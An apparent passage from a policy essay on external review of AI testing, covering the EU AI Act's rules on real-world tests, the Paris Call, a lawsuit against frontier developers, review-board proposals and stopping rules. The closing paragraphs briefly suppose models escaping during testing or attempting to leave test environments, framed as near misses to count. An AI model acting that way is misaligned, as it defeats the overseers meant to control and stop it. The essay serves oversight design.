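The EU requires something like board approval for some AI tests. Article 60 of the AI Act covers real-world tests of systems that the act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing. The company must submit a plan to a national authority and register the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law forbids this. A test can last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The authority can inspect the test without warning and stop it.

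Article 61 sets out what subjects must be told before they consent, including the test's purpose and duration, their right to leave without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the subjects and the police must delete their data afterwards.

These rules protect an applicant whose job interview is part of a test, but they barely apply to frontier AI. A company that tested its model as a recruiter on real applicants would need a plan and the applicants' consent, but it could release a preview of the same model to the public without either. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys, but that would still not cover a general release. The article also has no equivalent of section 111,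 since the authority does not have to find that the benefits justify the risks. It relies instead on getting consent and undoing harm, and neither is possible for a catastrophe.

### The Paris Call and the San Francisco lawsuit

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could be useful, since other companies may learn from one company's near miss. But the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and it does not specify who decides when testing is appropriate.

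Three days later, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings about the danger.

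A court order would bind the companies, which the Paris Call does not. Some California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm to the victims against its usefulness. If the judge uses that test, the case could produce the first official weighing of frontier AI's risks and benefits. But a judge is badly placed to do this, because the evidence is technical and disputed, the court has no staff to test models, and a decision about November's models might come after the companies have moved on to much stronger ones. The court that heard the Medicaid case in 1976 had an easier task because it could send Georgia's fees to a review board, and no such board exists for AI.

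### Work that moves out of a board's reach

Even a good board can review only the work submitted to it. Mollen warns that uneven rules can encourage "research ethics regulatory arbitrage", in which researchers avoid a requirement by placing part of a project where it doesn't apply. For example, a university team that could not get approval to collect certain data can let a company partner collect them. The team then works with existing data, which may need no review. Cornell's board reasoned that the Facebook study needed no review because the academics worked with existing data, though Mollen does not suggest that they meant to avoid review.

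Nobody knows how often researchers move their work deliberately to avoid review. In AI, the move can easily happen without that motive, because companies already have the computing power, the users and much of the talent. A researcher who leaves a university for an AI company may continue studying how chatbots affect people, with far more subjects and no outside review board. Stricter rules for universities alone would protect few people and might push more research into companies, where subjects face the same experiments with less protection.

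A rule based on the type of activity rather than who funds it would close this gap within one country, as Maryland's law tries to do. A company could still run the work abroad. It could also choose the most lenient board, as GAO's fictitious company could have done, unless the law assigned each case to a board or let every board see the others' refusals.

### Proposals for AI review boards

Yampolskiy also made his proposal for review boards of AI experts in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper he wrote with Joshua Fox. The boards would not restrict narrow AI, such as software that sorts mail. They could restrict work that might lead to general AI, with measures ranging from supervision to a complete ban.

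When the board was proposed, few projects had a realistic prospect of producing general AI, so sorting projects into categories might have left most researchers alone. Frontier companies now say openly that general AI is their goal, so the board would put all of their main projects in the restricted category. It would then have to choose between supervising and banning them, but the proposal contains no standard for that choice. It includes a comparison of risks and benefits only for safety research.

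Yampolskiy and Fox cite medicine as evidence that review boards can work even with limited power to enforce their decisions. They also mention the limits on genetic engineering that biologists agreed to at the 1975 Asilomar conference and largely followed. But those scientists mostly worked in universities and depended on grants, which gave their employers and funders influence over them.

The proposal also does not settle who would appoint the experts. If companies did, the boards would resemble Coast, but with even fewer customers. A government would have more legitimacy, though it might pick people who share its wish to win a race with other countries. Either way, many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies or hope to. A board could include these people as advisers but give votes only to members without a stake, including some from outside the field. The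 rules for medical boards already require part of this. Fixed terms and a budget from a general levy on the industry would protect the voting members' independence better than fees for each review.

Newer proposals would give the power to a public agency. In 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent body to license companies that develop the most capable models. A weaker bill they introduced in September 2025 would bar a company from deploying an advanced model unless it took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. A licensing body can refuse a license, but a company that takes part in testing has complied even if the results are alarming, unless the law also specifies which results are disqualifying.

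The pediatrician John Lantos proposed regional or national "research courts" for studies in children, according to MDedge. They would hear cases in public, publish their rulings and follow precedent, which might make decisions more consistent. Boards now decide in private, which is one reason they can disagree for years without noticing. Such a court would suit frontier AI because there are only a few companies and their releases raise the same questions each time. A published ruling that a 1 in 10,000 risk was too high for one company would be hard to ignore when the next company applied.

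Any of these bodies would have to act early. A monitoring committee that stops a drug trial ends the participants' exposure and keeps the unused pills in the pharmacy. An order to switch off a model that runs on its developer's computers has much the same effect, though businesses and hospitals may by then depend on the model and press for an exception. If the developer plans to let people download the model, the body would have to refuse before the first download. If the model might escape or cause damage during testing, the body would have to refuse before the developer connects it to the internet, or even before the developer trains it.

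A stopping rule for AI would also need events to count. The hormone trial's committee could wait for breast cancers to accumulate in two comparable groups. A committee overseeing an AI model would have no comparison group unaffected by the model, and it couldn't wait for catastrophes to accumulate. It could instead count near misses, such as a model's attempts to get out of a test environment or attacks that a filter stopped only at the last step, and decide in advance how many would suspend the model. The committee would need access to the company's internal records, and the company would have to be unable to change the limit after the count had begun.
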